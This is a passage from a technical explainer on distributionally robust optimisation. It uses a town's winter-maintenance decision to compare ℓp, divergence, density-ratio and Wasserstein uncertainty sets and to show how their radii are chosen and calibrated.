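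This can reverse a decision. If the contractor withdraws and the town uses an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.07, A's worst case is 2.92 with four kinds of winter and 3.04 with five. The fixed-price contract costs 3, so the town keeps its own crew if it lists four kinds and signs the contract if it lists five.

The ℓ2 distance is smaller when the same total change in probability is spread over more outcomes. Raising one probability by 0.1 adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the squared distance, but raising two by 0.05 each adds 0.005 in total. In general, spreading a change equally over m outcomes multiplies its ℓp norm by m^(1/p − 1), which is 1 for every m only when p = 1. The ℓ1 norm is therefore the only ℓp norm that does not depend on how the planner divides up the outcomes.

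Refining the whole list has a larger effect. If the planners replace each winter with a hundred equally likely variants that have the same loss, an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.1 allows the same distributions over the original four winters as a ball of radius 1 did before. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 corresponds to one of radius 10, so it allows every distribution over those winters. Someone who divides snowfall into centimetres instead of decimetres and keeps the same radius expresses more doubt without intending to. This matters less when the list comes from the problem itself, such as the faces of a die or the squares of a robot's grid.

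### Limits on the density ratio

The alternative is to limit the *density ratio* Lᵢ = wᵢ/ŵᵢ, the factor by which a candidate distribution multiplies each nominal probability. Splitting a scenario in two leaves the ratio unchanged if the probabilities of both halves are multiplied by the same factor, so averages of the ratio weighted by ŵ do not depend on how the scenarios are split.

The most common family of such limits uses the *Cressie–Read divergences*, which have an order k > 1 and a radius ρ. A distribution is in the ball if

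(Σ ŵᵢLᵢ^k − 1) / (k(k − 1)) ≤ ρ.

This is the same as requiring (Σ ŵᵢLᵢ^k)^(1/k) ≤ c_k(ρ), where c_k(ρ) = (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k). The left side is the L^k norm of the density ratio, an ℓp norm that weights each scenario by its nominal probability. At ρ = 0, every ratio must be 1. As k approaches 1, the divergence approaches the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The worst case again involves a dual exponent, k* = k/(k − 1). Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that it equals

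the minimum over η of η + c_k(ρ) × (Σ ŵᵢ(zᵢ − η)₊^k*)^(1/k*),

where (zᵢ − η)₊ is the amount by which a loss exceeds η, or zero if it does not. The argument for the upper bound resembles the one for ℓp balls. For any η, w·z equals η + Σ wᵢ(zᵢ − η). Dropping the negative terms can only increase the sum, because probabilities are not negative. Writing wᵢ as ŵᵢLᵢ and applying the weighted version of Hölder's inequality then gives the expression above. Here a single number η does the work of both the constant c and the raised losses t in the ℓp dual.

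**Order 2.** For k = 2 the divergence is half the χ² distance, and the worst case has a closed form:

ŵ·z + √(2ρ) × (the standard deviation of the losses under ŵ),

provided that no ratio reaches zero. Option A's standard deviation is 2.939. At ρ = 0.02 its worst case is 2.4 + 0.2 × 2.939 = 2.99, and the worst distribution is about (0.335, 0.292, 0.222, 0.152). In Duchi and Namkoong's formula the best η is −12.3, below every loss, so no term drops out. The closed form holds for option A up to ρ = 0.75, where the probability of a mild winter reaches zero. At ρ = 1.5 it gives 7.49, but the exact worst case is 7.35.

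The raw ℓ2 ball uses the unweighted standard deviation instead. When all n scenarios are equally likely, an ℓ2 ball of radius √(2ρ/n) is exactly the χ² ball, so a planner who applies the ℓ2 norm to raw records must shrink ε like 1/√n to keep ρ fixed.

Replacing the ℓ1 ball with the χ² ball makes little difference to the town's decision. Under the χ² ball, C overtakes A when the probability of a severe winter can rise by 1.5 percentage points, and B overtakes C at 16.3 points. Under the ℓ1 ball, the figures were 1.4 and 16.7.

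**A cap on every ratio.** The L^k norm approaches the largest ratio as k grows. With ρ fixed, c_k(ρ) falls to 1, so for k = ∞ the planner sets the cap directly, for example by allowing each scenario at most twice its nominal probability. The dual exponent is then 1, and the formula becomes the usual expression for CVaR. With a cap of 2, option A's worst distribution is (0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and its worst case is 4.4, the average over the worst half of outcomes. Shida and Ito state that with a cap of 1 + d, the worst case is the average after dropping the best d/(1 + d) of outcomes.

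Duchi and Namkoong interpret this set in terms of subpopulations. A distribution meets a cap of 1/α exactly when it describes some subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction α of the original population. CVaR is then the average loss in the worst subpopulation of that size, even if nobody knows how to identify its members. A hospital whose next patients may resemble some unknown fifth of its past ones would use a cap of 5.

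A cap on the ratio of each scenario's probability to its nominal value still allows the probability to fall to zero. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, also cover sets with both a lower limit l and an upper limit u on every ratio. The worst-case expected loss is then l times the nominal expected loss plus (1 − l) times a CVaR, which averages the worst (1 − l)/(u − l) of outcomes. If an expert says that each nominal probability is right to within a factor of two, then l = 0.5 and u = 2. Option A's worst distribution is then (0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2), and its worst case is 0.5 × 2.4 + 0.5 × 5.6 = 4.0.

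### Which part of the losses matters

Each ball penalises a different kind of spread. Gotoh and colleagues quantify this by calculating how fast the worst case rises as the radius grows from zero. They call this rate the *worst-case sensitivity* and argue that it should guide the choice of ball because it measures robustness. The table applies their results to option A and to the ski resort, whose losses are those of A in reverse order. A radius means something different for each ball, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

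| Ball | What the penalty measures | Option A | Ski resort |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | Half the range of the losses | 5 | 5 |
| χ², Kullback–Leibler and other smooth divergences | Standard deviation, up to a constant factor | 2.94 | 3.77 |
| Cap on the density ratio | Nominal expected loss minus the lowest loss | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| Huber contamination | Highest loss minus the nominal expected loss | 7.6 | 4.4 |

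The ℓ1 ball treats the town and the resort as equally fragile. A contamination ball makes the town look worse, because its highest loss is far above its average. A small cap on the ratio makes the resort look worse, because the worst case takes probability away from its one good outcome, a severe winter. At a small radius, the worst-case loss under a CVaR-type ball therefore depends on the lowest losses, although people often choose CVaR to control the highest ones. The radius must be larger before CVaR averages only the worst outcomes.

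Gotoh and colleagues warn that lowering one of these measures can raise another, and that the resulting decision may even be more fragile than the nominal optimum by that other measure. A planner should therefore calculate more than one measure for the chosen option, which takes a few minutes once the losses are in a table.

### Rare and unlisted events

The choice of ball matters most for events with a small nominal probability. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, study how much a ball of radius ρ can raise the probability of an event whose nominal probability is π. For the Cressie–Read ball with k = 2, the highest probability is π + √(2ρπ(1 − π)), or 1 once π reaches 1/(1 + 2ρ). For any fixed k > 1, the highest probability shrinks like π^(1 − 1/k) as π goes to zero. For a Kullback–Leibler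 ball it shrinks much more slowly, like ρ/log(1/π).

The next table compares four balls, with radii chosen so that each can raise a probability of 0.1 to about 0.16. The divergence balls have ρ = 0.02, the cap on the ratio is 1.6, and the ℓ1 radius is 0.12.

| Nominal probability | Ratio cap | k = 2 | Kullback–Leibler | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.165 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.030 | 0.036 | 0.07 |
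| 0.0001 | 0.00016 | 0.0021 | 0.0063 | 0.0601 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000016 | 0.00020 | 0.0029 | 0.060001 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |

For common events, the k = 2 and Kullback–Leibler balls give nearly the same results, with worst cases of 2.99 and 3.02 for option A. For a one-in-a-million event, the Kullback–Leibler figure is about fourteen times higher. A planner facing a catastrophic but very unlikely scenario should decide which column better describes the uncertainty about its probability, because the catastrophe's loss multiplies the difference between the two figures.

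As the last row shows, a density-ratio ball can never give probability to a scenario that has none, because it multiplies nominal probabilities. In Bayraksan and Love's terms, reported by Rahimian and Mehrotra, a ball *pops* a scenario when it raises a zero probability above zero, and *suppresses* one when it lowers a positive probability to zero. The total variation ball can do both, while the Kullback–Leibler ball can only suppress. For option A, the Kullback–Leibler ball suppresses three scenarios at once when ρ reaches log 10 ≈ 2.3, where all the probability can be on severe winters.

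Suppose the planners list a fifth kind of winter, an ice storm with a loss of 30, that does not occur in their twenty-year record. If they use observed frequencies, its nominal probability is zero. An ℓ1 ball of radius 0.1 can give it probability 0.05, which raises A's worst case from 2.9 to 3.9. A density-ratio ball of any size gives it probability zero. A winter with a true probability of 5% would be missing from a record of twenty independent winters 36% of the time, so its absence is weak evidence that it cannot happen.

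If the event is possible, the planners can use the ℓ1 ball or give the event a small positive nominal probability before applying a density-ratio ball. The k = 2 ball in the table can raise the ice storm's probability from 0.01 to 0.03. If the event is impossible, such as a robot jumping through a wall, the ℓ1 ball's ability to pop it is a defect, which the planners can remove by fixing the event's probability at zero. Kuhn and colleagues cover both cases, with duality theorems for divergence balls and for restricted versions that exclude popped scenarios.

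When the losses have no upper limit, the ℓ1 worst case is infinite at every positive radius, because probability can be added anywhere. Chen and colleagues avoid this by estimating from data a bounded region that contains most of the probability. They let the added probability fall anywhere inside the region and use a separate condition on the losses to bound the contribution from outside it.

Density-ratio balls can also give an infinite worst case when the nominal distribution is heavy-tailed. Duchi and Namkoong note that the worst case for order k is finite if the losses have a finite moment of order k*, and that a Kullback–Leibler ball requires a finite exponential moment. An insurer whose claims have a finite mean but an infinite variance can therefore use CVaR but not a k = 2 ball.

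### How much data each ball needs

When the nominal distribution comes from a sample, a ball that lets rare events become much more likely requires more data, because the worst case then depends on events the sample may not contain. Duchi and Namkoong fix the radius and compare the learned decision's worst-case loss with the lowest achievable, taking both worst cases over a ball around the true distribution. For bounded losses, the gap shrinks with the sample size n like n^(−1/max(k*, 2)), up to logarithmic factors, and they prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than such factors.

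For k ≥ 2 the rate is 1/√n, so halving the gap takes four times as much data. It takes eight times as much for k = 1.5, where the dual exponent is 3, and 64 times as much for k = 1.2. A smaller k protects against larger shifts, but it also raises the moment of the losses above η that appears in the formula, and high moments are hard to estimate from a sample.

A Kullback–Leibler ball needs an even larger sample. *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences* (2026) proves upper and lower bounds on the sample size needed to estimate its worst case, and both grow exponentially as the required error shrinks. This is because the worst case can make very rare events much more likely, so the sample has to be large enough to establish how rare they are. At ρ = 0.02, an event's worst-case probability is below 0.002 only if its nominal probability is below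 about one in 30 million, and below 0.001 only if its nominal probability is below about one in 1.3 trillion. With k = 2, the corresponding nominal probabilities are about one in 11,000 and one in 42,000.

Aigner-Horev and colleagues study how much data it takes to learn a rule that sorts cases into two types, when the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. If some available rule makes no mistakes, the sample needed for a robust error rate of e grows like 1/e^(k*), compared with 1/e without robustness. With k = 2, halving the error takes four times as much data instead of twice as much. If every rule makes some mistakes, the exponent is max(k*, 2), so for k ≥ 2 it is the same as in ordinary learning. Earlier upper bounds for this case grew like 1/e⁴ when k = 2, and the new bound grows like 1/e², up to logarithmic factors. The paper does not settle the Kullback–Leibler case.

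Their analysis also shows that a density-ratio ball gives no reason to choose a different rule when losses are 0 or 1. A rule's worst-case error rate then depends only on its nominal error rate, and a higher nominal rate never gives a lower worst case. A rule with the lowest nominal error rate is therefore also a robust optimum, whatever k and ρ are, and the robust calculation only adds a guarantee for it. Robustness can change the choice only when some mistakes have larger losses than others, as in the snow example, or when the planner adds constraints to the ball.

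*Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2026) bounds the gap between a model's worst-case loss on its training data and on held-out data. The bound is small when the model's predictions carry little information about which records it trained on and when replacing a few records barely changes the worst-case loss. The bound has no extra term for the many reweightings the ball allows.

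### Moving outcomes instead of reweighting them

All of these balls keep the outcomes fixed and change their probabilities. A *Wasserstein ball*, or transport ball, limits the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn the nominal distribution into another, measured in the units of the outcome, such as centimetres of snow.

A transport ball can include outcomes that are missing from the original list. Earlier, the planners represented a hard winter by 49 cm of snow, just below the 50 cm at which the contractor's surcharge starts. Hard winters have probability 0.2, so moving them all to 51 cm takes an average movement of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 cm. A transport ball of that radius therefore contains a distribution in which the surcharge applies. No ℓp or density-ratio ball on the original list does, because those balls only change the probabilities of the listed outcomes.

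The dual norm applies here to the slope of the loss. If the loss is linear in the outcome, with slope vector h, and outcomes can take any value, the worst case is

the nominal expected loss + ε‖h‖*,

where ‖·‖* is the dual of the norm that measures travel. Bomze, de Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-dependent distributionally robust standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity*, obtain this result by showing that the means of the distributions in the ball themselves fill a ball around the nominal mean. With a linear loss only the mean matters, so the problem reduces to finding the worst mean. Suppose clearing snow costs €4,000 per centimetre in the hills and €3,000 per centimetre in the valley. With Euclidean distance and a radius of 2 cm, the penalty is 2 × √(4,000² + 3,000²) = €10,000. If the distance adds up the changes in the two districts instead, the dual norm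 takes the larger slope, and the penalty is €8,000.

Wei, Yu and Zhang, in *A Gauge Set Framework for Flexible Robustness Design*, treat both kinds of ball in one framework. Their dual problem replaces the loss with a function at least as large in every outcome, as the exact ℓp formula does, and penalises how much that function varies. It penalises the function's range for the total variation ball, its weighted 2-norm for the χ² ball, and its steepest slope for the type-1 Wasserstein ball, which limits the average distance that probability mass moves.

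A penalty on the slope can leave the decision unchanged. Gotoh and colleagues show this for a standard inventory problem, and the town's salt order has the same structure. For any order up to 1,000 tonnes, each tonne of demand beyond the order costs €300. If demand has no upper limit, a transport ball with a radius of 20 tonnes adds 20 × 300 = €6,000 to the worst case of every such order. The best order therefore remains the nominal optimum of 400 tonnes, whereas an ℓ1 ball of radius 0.2 moves it to 600. This does not show that 400 tonnes is robust, because the transport ball adds the same amount whatever the town orders.

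In other problems the transport ball gives the more plausible worst case. In a numerical test, *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) compared it with a ball based on Burg entropy, another divergence. The worst distribution under the divergence was lopsided and had gaps in its support, and the paper describes the worst distribution under the transport distance as more realistic. A divergence ignores the distance between outcomes, so its worst distribution can put no probability on one value of demand while leaving the probability of the neighbouring value unchanged.

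### Matching the ball to the doubt

Duchi and Namkoong regard the right choice of divergence as an open question in general, but the reason for doubting the nominal distribution often narrows the choice. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Şen, Selvi and colleagues, 2026) matches common flaws in data to balls. For outliers, it suggests a total variation ball whose radius reflects their share of the records. For bounded measurement noise, it suggests an ∞-Wasserstein ball, in which no outcome moves further than the noise bound. For samples from a population that differs from the target, it suggests a 2-Wasserstein ball, which limits the average squared distance that outcomes move.

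When several doubts or sources of evidence apply, each with its own ball, Şen and colleagues use the intersection of the balls, which is less conservative than merging the sources into a single ball. On a fixed list of scenarios, the intersection only adds convex constraints to the program. For transport balls around different samples, the exact reformulation grows exponentially with the number of sources, so they develop approximations. How large to make each ball depends on the same evidence.

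Each row of the table starts with a doubt about the nominal distribution, and the last column describes the worst case. That description holds at any radius in the subgroup and measurement rows, and in the other rows while the ball is small enough that no probability reaches zero.

| Doubt | Ball | Effect on the expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Any event's probability may be off by a few points, or a few records are wrong | ℓ1 (total variation) | Adds ε times half the range of the losses |
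| Each scenario has its own range, and the errors may coincide | ℓ∞ | Adds ε times the sum of the distances from the median loss |
| The probabilities are frequencies from a limited number of independent records | Density ratio, k = 2 | Adds a multiple of the standard deviation |
| An expert's probabilities are right to within a known factor | Floor and cap on the density ratio | Mixes the nominal expected loss with a CVaR |
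| The next cases may come from an unknown subgroup of the recorded ones | Cap on the density ratio | Replaces the expected loss with a CVaR |
| A share of future cases may be unlike the recorded ones | Huber contamination | Mixes the nominal expected loss with the highest loss |
| The outcomes were measured with bounded error | ∞-Wasserstein | Replaces each loss with the highest one within the error bound |
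| The outcomes themselves may drift, for example towards more snow | 2-Wasserstein | Adds ε times the dual norm of the slope, if the loss is linear |

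## Choosing the radius

The planners' best guess ŵ can be wrong because twenty winters are a small sample and because the climate may change. More records reduce the sampling error but not the error from a changing climate. Duchi and Namkoong therefore choose the radius ρ of a divergence ball according to its purpose. They shrink ρ in proportion to 1/n, where n is now the number of observations, to bound the expected loss under the distribution that produced the data, but keep it fixed to protect against a shift in that distribution.

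A planner who is unsure both how well ŵ estimates the past distribution and how far the future distribution will differ from the past one can set the radius to the sum of two allowances, one for each uncertainty. By the triangle inequality, the distance from ŵ to the future distribution is at most the distance from ŵ to the past distribution plus the distance from the past distribution to the future one. Only the first of these two distances shrinks as records accumulate.

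### Radii that contain the true distribution

A common way to allow for sampling error is to choose a radius large enough that the ball contains the true distribution with probability 95%. When it does, no option's true expected loss exceeds its worst-case expected loss over the ball. The calculations below assume independent observations from one distribution and use a hundred recorded winters with frequencies (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1).

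**ℓ1.** The ℓ1 distance is twice the largest gap between the observed frequency and the true probability of any event. Four scenarios form 2⁴ − 2 = 14 events, leaving out the impossible and the certain one. By Hoeffding's inequality, the frequency of any one event exceeds its probability by ε/2 or more with probability at most exp(−nε²/2). Adding up the 14 events gives 14 exp(−nε²/2), which equals 0.05 at

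ε = √(2 ln(14/0.05)/n) = 0.336.

Qian, Fruit and colleagues (2020), in *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables*, state this inequality, which Weissman and colleagues proved in 2003.

**ℓ2.** Replacing one record moves 1/n of frequency from one scenario to another, which changes the ℓ2 distance by at most √2/n. By McDiarmid's inequality, a quantity that no single observation can change by more than d exceeds its mean by t or more with probability at most exp(−2t²/(nd²)). Here that bound is exp(−nt²), which equals 0.05 at t = √(ln 20/n) = 0.173. The mean distance is at most 1/√n = 0.1, because the mean squared distance is Σ wᵢ(1 − wᵢ)/n. Adding the two gives a radius of 0.273, whatever the number of scenarios. *Explicit Bounds for Entropy Concentration under Linear Constraints* (2011) gives this derivation, and *ℓp Testing and Learning of Discrete Distributions* (2014)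 extends it to other norms. One record changes an ℓp distance by at most 2^(1/p)/n, so for p = 3 the radius is 0.254.

**ℓ∞.** Hoeffding's inequality applied to each scenario in both directions gives 8 exp(−2nε²), which equals 0.05 at ε = √(ln 160/(2n)) = 0.159.

The ℓ1 radius is larger than the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ radii, but it adds the least to option A's expected loss (1.68, compared with 2.04 for ℓ2 and 1.91 for ℓ∞).

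These bounds hold for every distribution, so they are loose for most. *Privacy with Estimation Guarantees* (2017) quotes the full form of the Weissman inequality, which gives a smaller radius if no event has a probability near one half. If one scenario had probability 0.95, the ℓ1 radius would fall from 0.336 to 0.263. The town's radius stays the same because mild and severe winters together have probability 0.5. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution* (2018) tightens the ℓ1 bound by first bounding the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For ℓ∞, *Distribution Estimation under the Infinity Norm* (2024) derives a radius from the variances of the frequencies, so scenarios with tiny probabilities add little to it.

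No such refinement removes the ℓ1 radius's dependence on the number of scenarios. A lemma published in 2017 gave a radius of √(2 ln(1/0.05)/n) regardless of that number. Qian and colleagues argue that the lemma may be wrong, because with S equally likely scenarios the typical ℓ1 distance grows like √S. In large samples its mean is √(2(S − 1)/(πn)). With eleven or more scenarios, this mean is larger than the lemma's radius, which the distance is supposed to exceed only 5% of the time.

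The ℓ2 radius does not grow in this way, but its penalty still does. Suppose the planners split each winter into a hundred equally likely variants, as before. The ℓ1 radius rises to 2.37, and since no two distributions are more than 2 apart in ℓ1 distance, the ℓ1 ball contains every distribution. The ℓ2 radius stays at 0.273, but the ℓ2 ball now contains every distribution over the original four winters, so A's worst case is 10 with either ball.

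### Covering one expected loss at a time

The radius of a density-ratio ball can be based on the statistics of the observed frequencies. Jin and colleagues give the standard large-sample radius, which for the k = 2 ball is ρ = χ²/(2n), where χ² is the 95% quantile of a chi-squared distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are scenarios. With four scenarios that quantile is 7.81, so ρ = 0.039 and A's penalty is √0.0781 × 2.939 = 0.82. This ball is also meant to contain the true distribution 95% of the time, but it accounts for how much each frequency varies.

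The textbook one-sided confidence bound for a single mean gives an even smaller penalty. It adds 1.645 standard errors to the average loss, or 1.645 × 2.939/√100 = 0.48 for A. The last column of the table shows how many records, with the same frequencies, the town would need before C's bound fell below B's certain cost of 3.

| Method | Radius at n = 100 | Penalty for A | Penalty for C | Best option | Records needed for C to beat B |
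|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 ball | 0.336 | 1.68 | 0.504 | B | 102 |
| ℓ2 ball | 0.273 | 2.04 | 0.669 | B | 179 |
| ℓ∞ ball | 0.159 | 1.91 | 0.637 | B | 163 |
| k = 2 ball | ρ = 0.039 | 0.82 | 0.258 | C | 27 |
| Bound for each mean | none | 0.48 | 0.152 | C | 10 |

The town has twenty records, so the choice of method decides which contract it signs. The methods in the last two rows rely on large-sample approximations, which are rough here because only two severe winters are on record.

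The bound holds whenever the ball contains the true distribution, but it can also hold when the ball does not. Suppose severe winters never happen and the true distribution is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0). This distribution may lie outside the ball, but the bound would still hold because A's true expected loss would be 1.4, far below its estimate of 2.4. With four scenarios, errors in the frequencies have three independent directions, and only one changes A's expected loss. If the planners replace 7.81 with 1.645² = 2.71, the k = 2 ball reproduces the bound for the mean. In large samples, this smaller ball contains the true distribution only about 56% of the time, but its worst-case expected loss for A is at least the true expected loss 95% of the time.

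Empirical likelihood is a statistical method that derives confidence intervals for a mean from reweightings of the sample. Duchi and Namkoong point out that robust optimisation over a divergence ball with radius ρ/n corresponds to a generalised empirical-likelihood bound on the expected loss.

#### Allowing for the choice of option

The bound of 0.48 is valid for an option chosen in advance, but the planners choose the option after seeing the data, so the optimizer's curse applies. Blanchet and Shapiro (2023), in *Statistical Limit Theorems in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, derive the large-sample distribution of the optimal robust value. If one option is strictly best, their result implies that the multiplier of 1.645 is still enough, because with enough data the planners will identify that option. With a hundred records they can't yet do so, because A and C differ by 0.1 in estimated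 loss and the standard error of that difference is 0.21.

A simple remedy is to split the 5% error probability between the two uncertain options, which raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 1.96 and A's penalty from 0.48 to 0.58. Covering every possible loss vector on the four scenarios at once requires a multiplier of √7.81 = 2.80, which corresponds to the k = 2 ball in the table. The full ball is worth using, despite its larger size, if the planners do not yet know which options they will compare, or if they will hand the set to other departments.

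Gupta's *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* avoids the selection problem by using a Bayesian guarantee. The planner updates a prior over distributions on the data, then chooses the ambiguity set so that any option meeting a constraint for every distribution in the set also meets it with posterior probability at least 95%. Because this probability is conditional on the data, the planner can choose an option after seeing them without enlarging the set.

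Gupta compares this guarantee with the usual one using the example of a manager who stocks many products. The usual guarantee limits the share of failures among products with the same true demand, while the Bayesian one limits it among products with the same sales record. The Bayesian guarantee depends on the prior, but Gupta proves that with enough data the solutions often satisfy the usual guarantee too.

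In large samples, the smallest convex set that meets Gupta's requirement has the multiplier 1.645. A divergence ball that covers the whole distribution is 1.70 times as large with three degrees of freedom, 2.60 times with ten and 3.41 times with twenty. Gupta also constructs a set that meets the requirement for any sample size. It limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, its radius does not depend on the number of scenarios, and in large samples it is 1.49 times as large as the smallest set. With four scenarios it does not help the town, because A's worst case under a uniform prior is 3.27, against 3.22 for the k = 2 ball.

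The smaller sets satisfy the guarantee for quantities that are linear or concave in the probabilities, such as an expected loss or a CVaR. Gupta proves that a set must be about as large as a full confidence region to also satisfy it for a certain convex quadratic function of the probabilities.

#### Comparing the penalty with sampling error

Blanchet and Shapiro distinguish three cases by how fast the radius shrinks as the sample grows. If it shrinks quickly, the robust penalty is negligible next to the sampling error. At a critical rate the two are comparable, and if the radius shrinks more slowly, the penalty dominates. They say that radii chosen to contain the true distribution typically belong to the last case, and that such radii suit only a planner who expects conditions substantially different from those in the data.

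This is too strong for a fixed list of four scenarios, because the k = 2 ball's penalty shrinks at the same rate as the sampling error and stays 1.7 times as large as the bound for one mean. The problem is serious when the number of scenarios grows with the data, as it does when each record is its own scenario.

The critical rate for the radius is 1/n for smooth divergences, because the penalty is proportional to the square root of the radius. For the ℓ1 ball it is 1/√n, because the penalty is proportional to the radius. An ℓ1 radius of 1/n allows only half of one record's probability to move.

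The planners can keep the ℓ1 ball and avoid its large coverage radius by calibrating the worst case directly. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026) defines the certificate radius as the smallest radius that gives a valid bound on the chosen option's loss, and proves that it is never larger than the smallest radius that covers the distribution. The certificate radius depends on the losses and options. For the town, an ℓ1 radius of 0.097 reproduces A's one-sided bound at a hundred records, and 0.101 reproduces C's. With the town's twenty records, the radii are 0.22 and 0.23, and the best option is C.

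### When the future may differ from the past

Sampling theory gives no radius for a future shift in the distribution, since the records contain no observations from the future. Past shifts are the most direct guide. The planners could divide a longer record into periods and measure the distances between their empirical distributions, but short periods differ by chance even when the underlying distribution stays the same. For example, two samples of twenty winters drawn from ŵ are on average about 0.4 apart in ℓ1 distance.

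The planners can subtract sampling noise from the squared ℓ2 distance, because on average that distance equals the squared true shift plus the sampling variances of the two sets of frequencies, which they can estimate. Suppose an early period of twenty winters has frequencies (0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05) and a later one (0.3, 0.3, 0.25, 0.15). The squared distance is 0.06, and the noise term, Σ ŵᵢ(1 − ŵᵢ)/19 summed over both periods, is 0.072. The difference between the periods, including the threefold rise in severe winters, is therefore no larger than chance would produce on average. The climate may still have changed, because periods this short could hide a large shift. Records from several nearby towns would reduce the noise, but by less than the same number of independent records would, because neighbouring towns share the same weather.

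A stress scenario is a specific future that the planners consider plausible enough to guard against. Suppose climatologists think severe winters could become twice as likely at the expense of mild ones, so that the distribution becomes (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2). The smallest ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls around ŵ that contain this distribution give A worst cases of 3.4, 3.46 and 3.6. The stress scenario is A's worst distribution in the ℓ1 ball, so using that ball is no more cautious than planning for the scenario itself. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls give higher values because they also contain distributions that are worse for A and that nobody proposed.

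Balls are symmetric, so each of these also contains the opposite shift, towards milder winters. If the evidence favours one direction, the planners should move the centre that way before choosing a radius. For example, an ℓ1 ball of radius 0.1 around (0.35, 0.3, 0.2, 0.15) contains both ŵ and the stress scenario. With this ball, A's worst case remains 3.4, but the worst case of the ski resort, which loses money in mild winters, falls from 6.6 to 5.6.

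With enough records, the planners can also choose the radius by testing it on unusual data. Random splits are a poor test for this purpose, because each part resembles the rest. Duchi and Namkoong recommend deliberately unrepresentative splits:

1. Sort the records by outcome and divide them into five equal groups.
2. Put 80% of each group into a common training set and hold out the rest.
3. For each candidate radius and divergence order, find the robust decision on the training set.
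4. Score it by its loss on the worst of the five held-out groups, and keep the candidate with the best score.

If a small sample from a worse-than-average population is available, practitioners tune the radius on that. This is a heuristic, and the guarantee still covers only shifts inside the chosen ball. For the town, holding out whole decades would be closer to the shift the planners fear than sorting winters by snowfall. Scoring by the snowiest fifth of winters would favour whichever option is cheapest in heavy snow, even if the climate were stable.

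### Learning the centre and the radius

Recent methods estimate the radius from data on similar problems, and some also centre the ball on a forecast instead of the observed frequencies. Guo observes that the standard guarantee holds for any centre, provided the ball contains the true distribution with the required probability. A ball centred on a good forecast may need a smaller radius.

Guo sets the radius by split-conformal calibration:

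1. Train a model to predict the distance between the centre and the true distribution from features such as the sample size and volatility.
2. On separate calibration problems, record how far the true distance exceeded the prediction.
3. With T calibration problems, sort these excesses and take the one at position 0.95(T + 1), rounded up. Add it to the prediction for the new problem.

If the calibration problems and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the resulting ball contains the true distribution at least 95% of the time on average over such problems. The method needs at least 19 calibration problems, each with a known distance or an upper bound on it. A single town has no such collection, but it might build one from weather stations with very long records by treating each long record as the truth and twenty winters from it as the sample.

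Exchangeability fails when the data distribution changes over time. Guo simulated a series of 1,500 steps with an abrupt change and measured coverage with a numerical proxy. A fixed calibration covered the distribution at 59% of the steps, and a rule that adjusted the radius during the series covered it at 95%. Better coverage did not reliably improve decisions in this study.

*Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) trains a radius that varies with current conditions, targeting a high quantile of the forecast error. At the 95% level, the training loss penalises a radius that is too small nineteen times as heavily as one that is too large by the same amount. Other terms in the objective keep the radius from growing without limit and reward good decisions. The forecast error is the distance between the predicted mean and one realised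 outcome, so it stays large even when the forecast distribution is exactly right. A radius trained on it therefore reflects the variability of outcomes as well as uncertainty about the distribution.

Other methods choose the radius to make the certificate hold. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) recomputes the decision at each candidate radius and checks, on held-out batches, how often the robust value covers the realised loss. If no candidate reaches the target rate, it doubles the largest radius until one does. Picking the radius with the lowest validation loss instead gives no assurance that the bound holds.

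A ball with a single radius may also have the wrong shape. *Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2026) instead tunes a vector of radii. It simulates samples from several candidate distributions, computes the radii needed to contain the distribution behind each sample, and scales a common pattern of radii to the largest scale any candidate requires. *Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets* (Ohnemus, Fochesato and colleagues, 2025) uses the decision loss to shape a transport ball, so as to avoid guarding against errors that do not affect the decision. Its training method provably converges to a critical point, which may not give the best shape.

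### How large the radius must be to change the decision

The planners can also ask how wrong ŵ would have to be before they chose differently. The *break-even radius* is the distance from ŵ to the nearest distribution at which another option does equally well. They can calculate it without choosing a confidence level.

Suppose option a has a lower nominal expected loss than option b by a gap g. A shift v closes the gap when v·(z_a − z_b) = g. By the dual-norm formula, a shift of size ε can raise this product by at most ε times the centred dual norm of the difference in losses. So

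break-even radius = g / (the minimum over constants c of ‖z_a − z_b − c‖q),

as long as the shift leaves no probability negative. For A and C the gap is 0.1 and the difference in losses is (−2, 0, 1, 5), with a half-range of 3.5. The ℓ1 break-even radius is 0.1/3.5 = 0.029, which is the shift of 1.4 percentage points found earlier. The standard error of the frequency of severe winters is 6.7 points with twenty records and 3 points with a hundred, so the records give no real support for A's lead over C. At the ℓ1 coverage radius, the town would need about 14,000 winters on record before it chose A.

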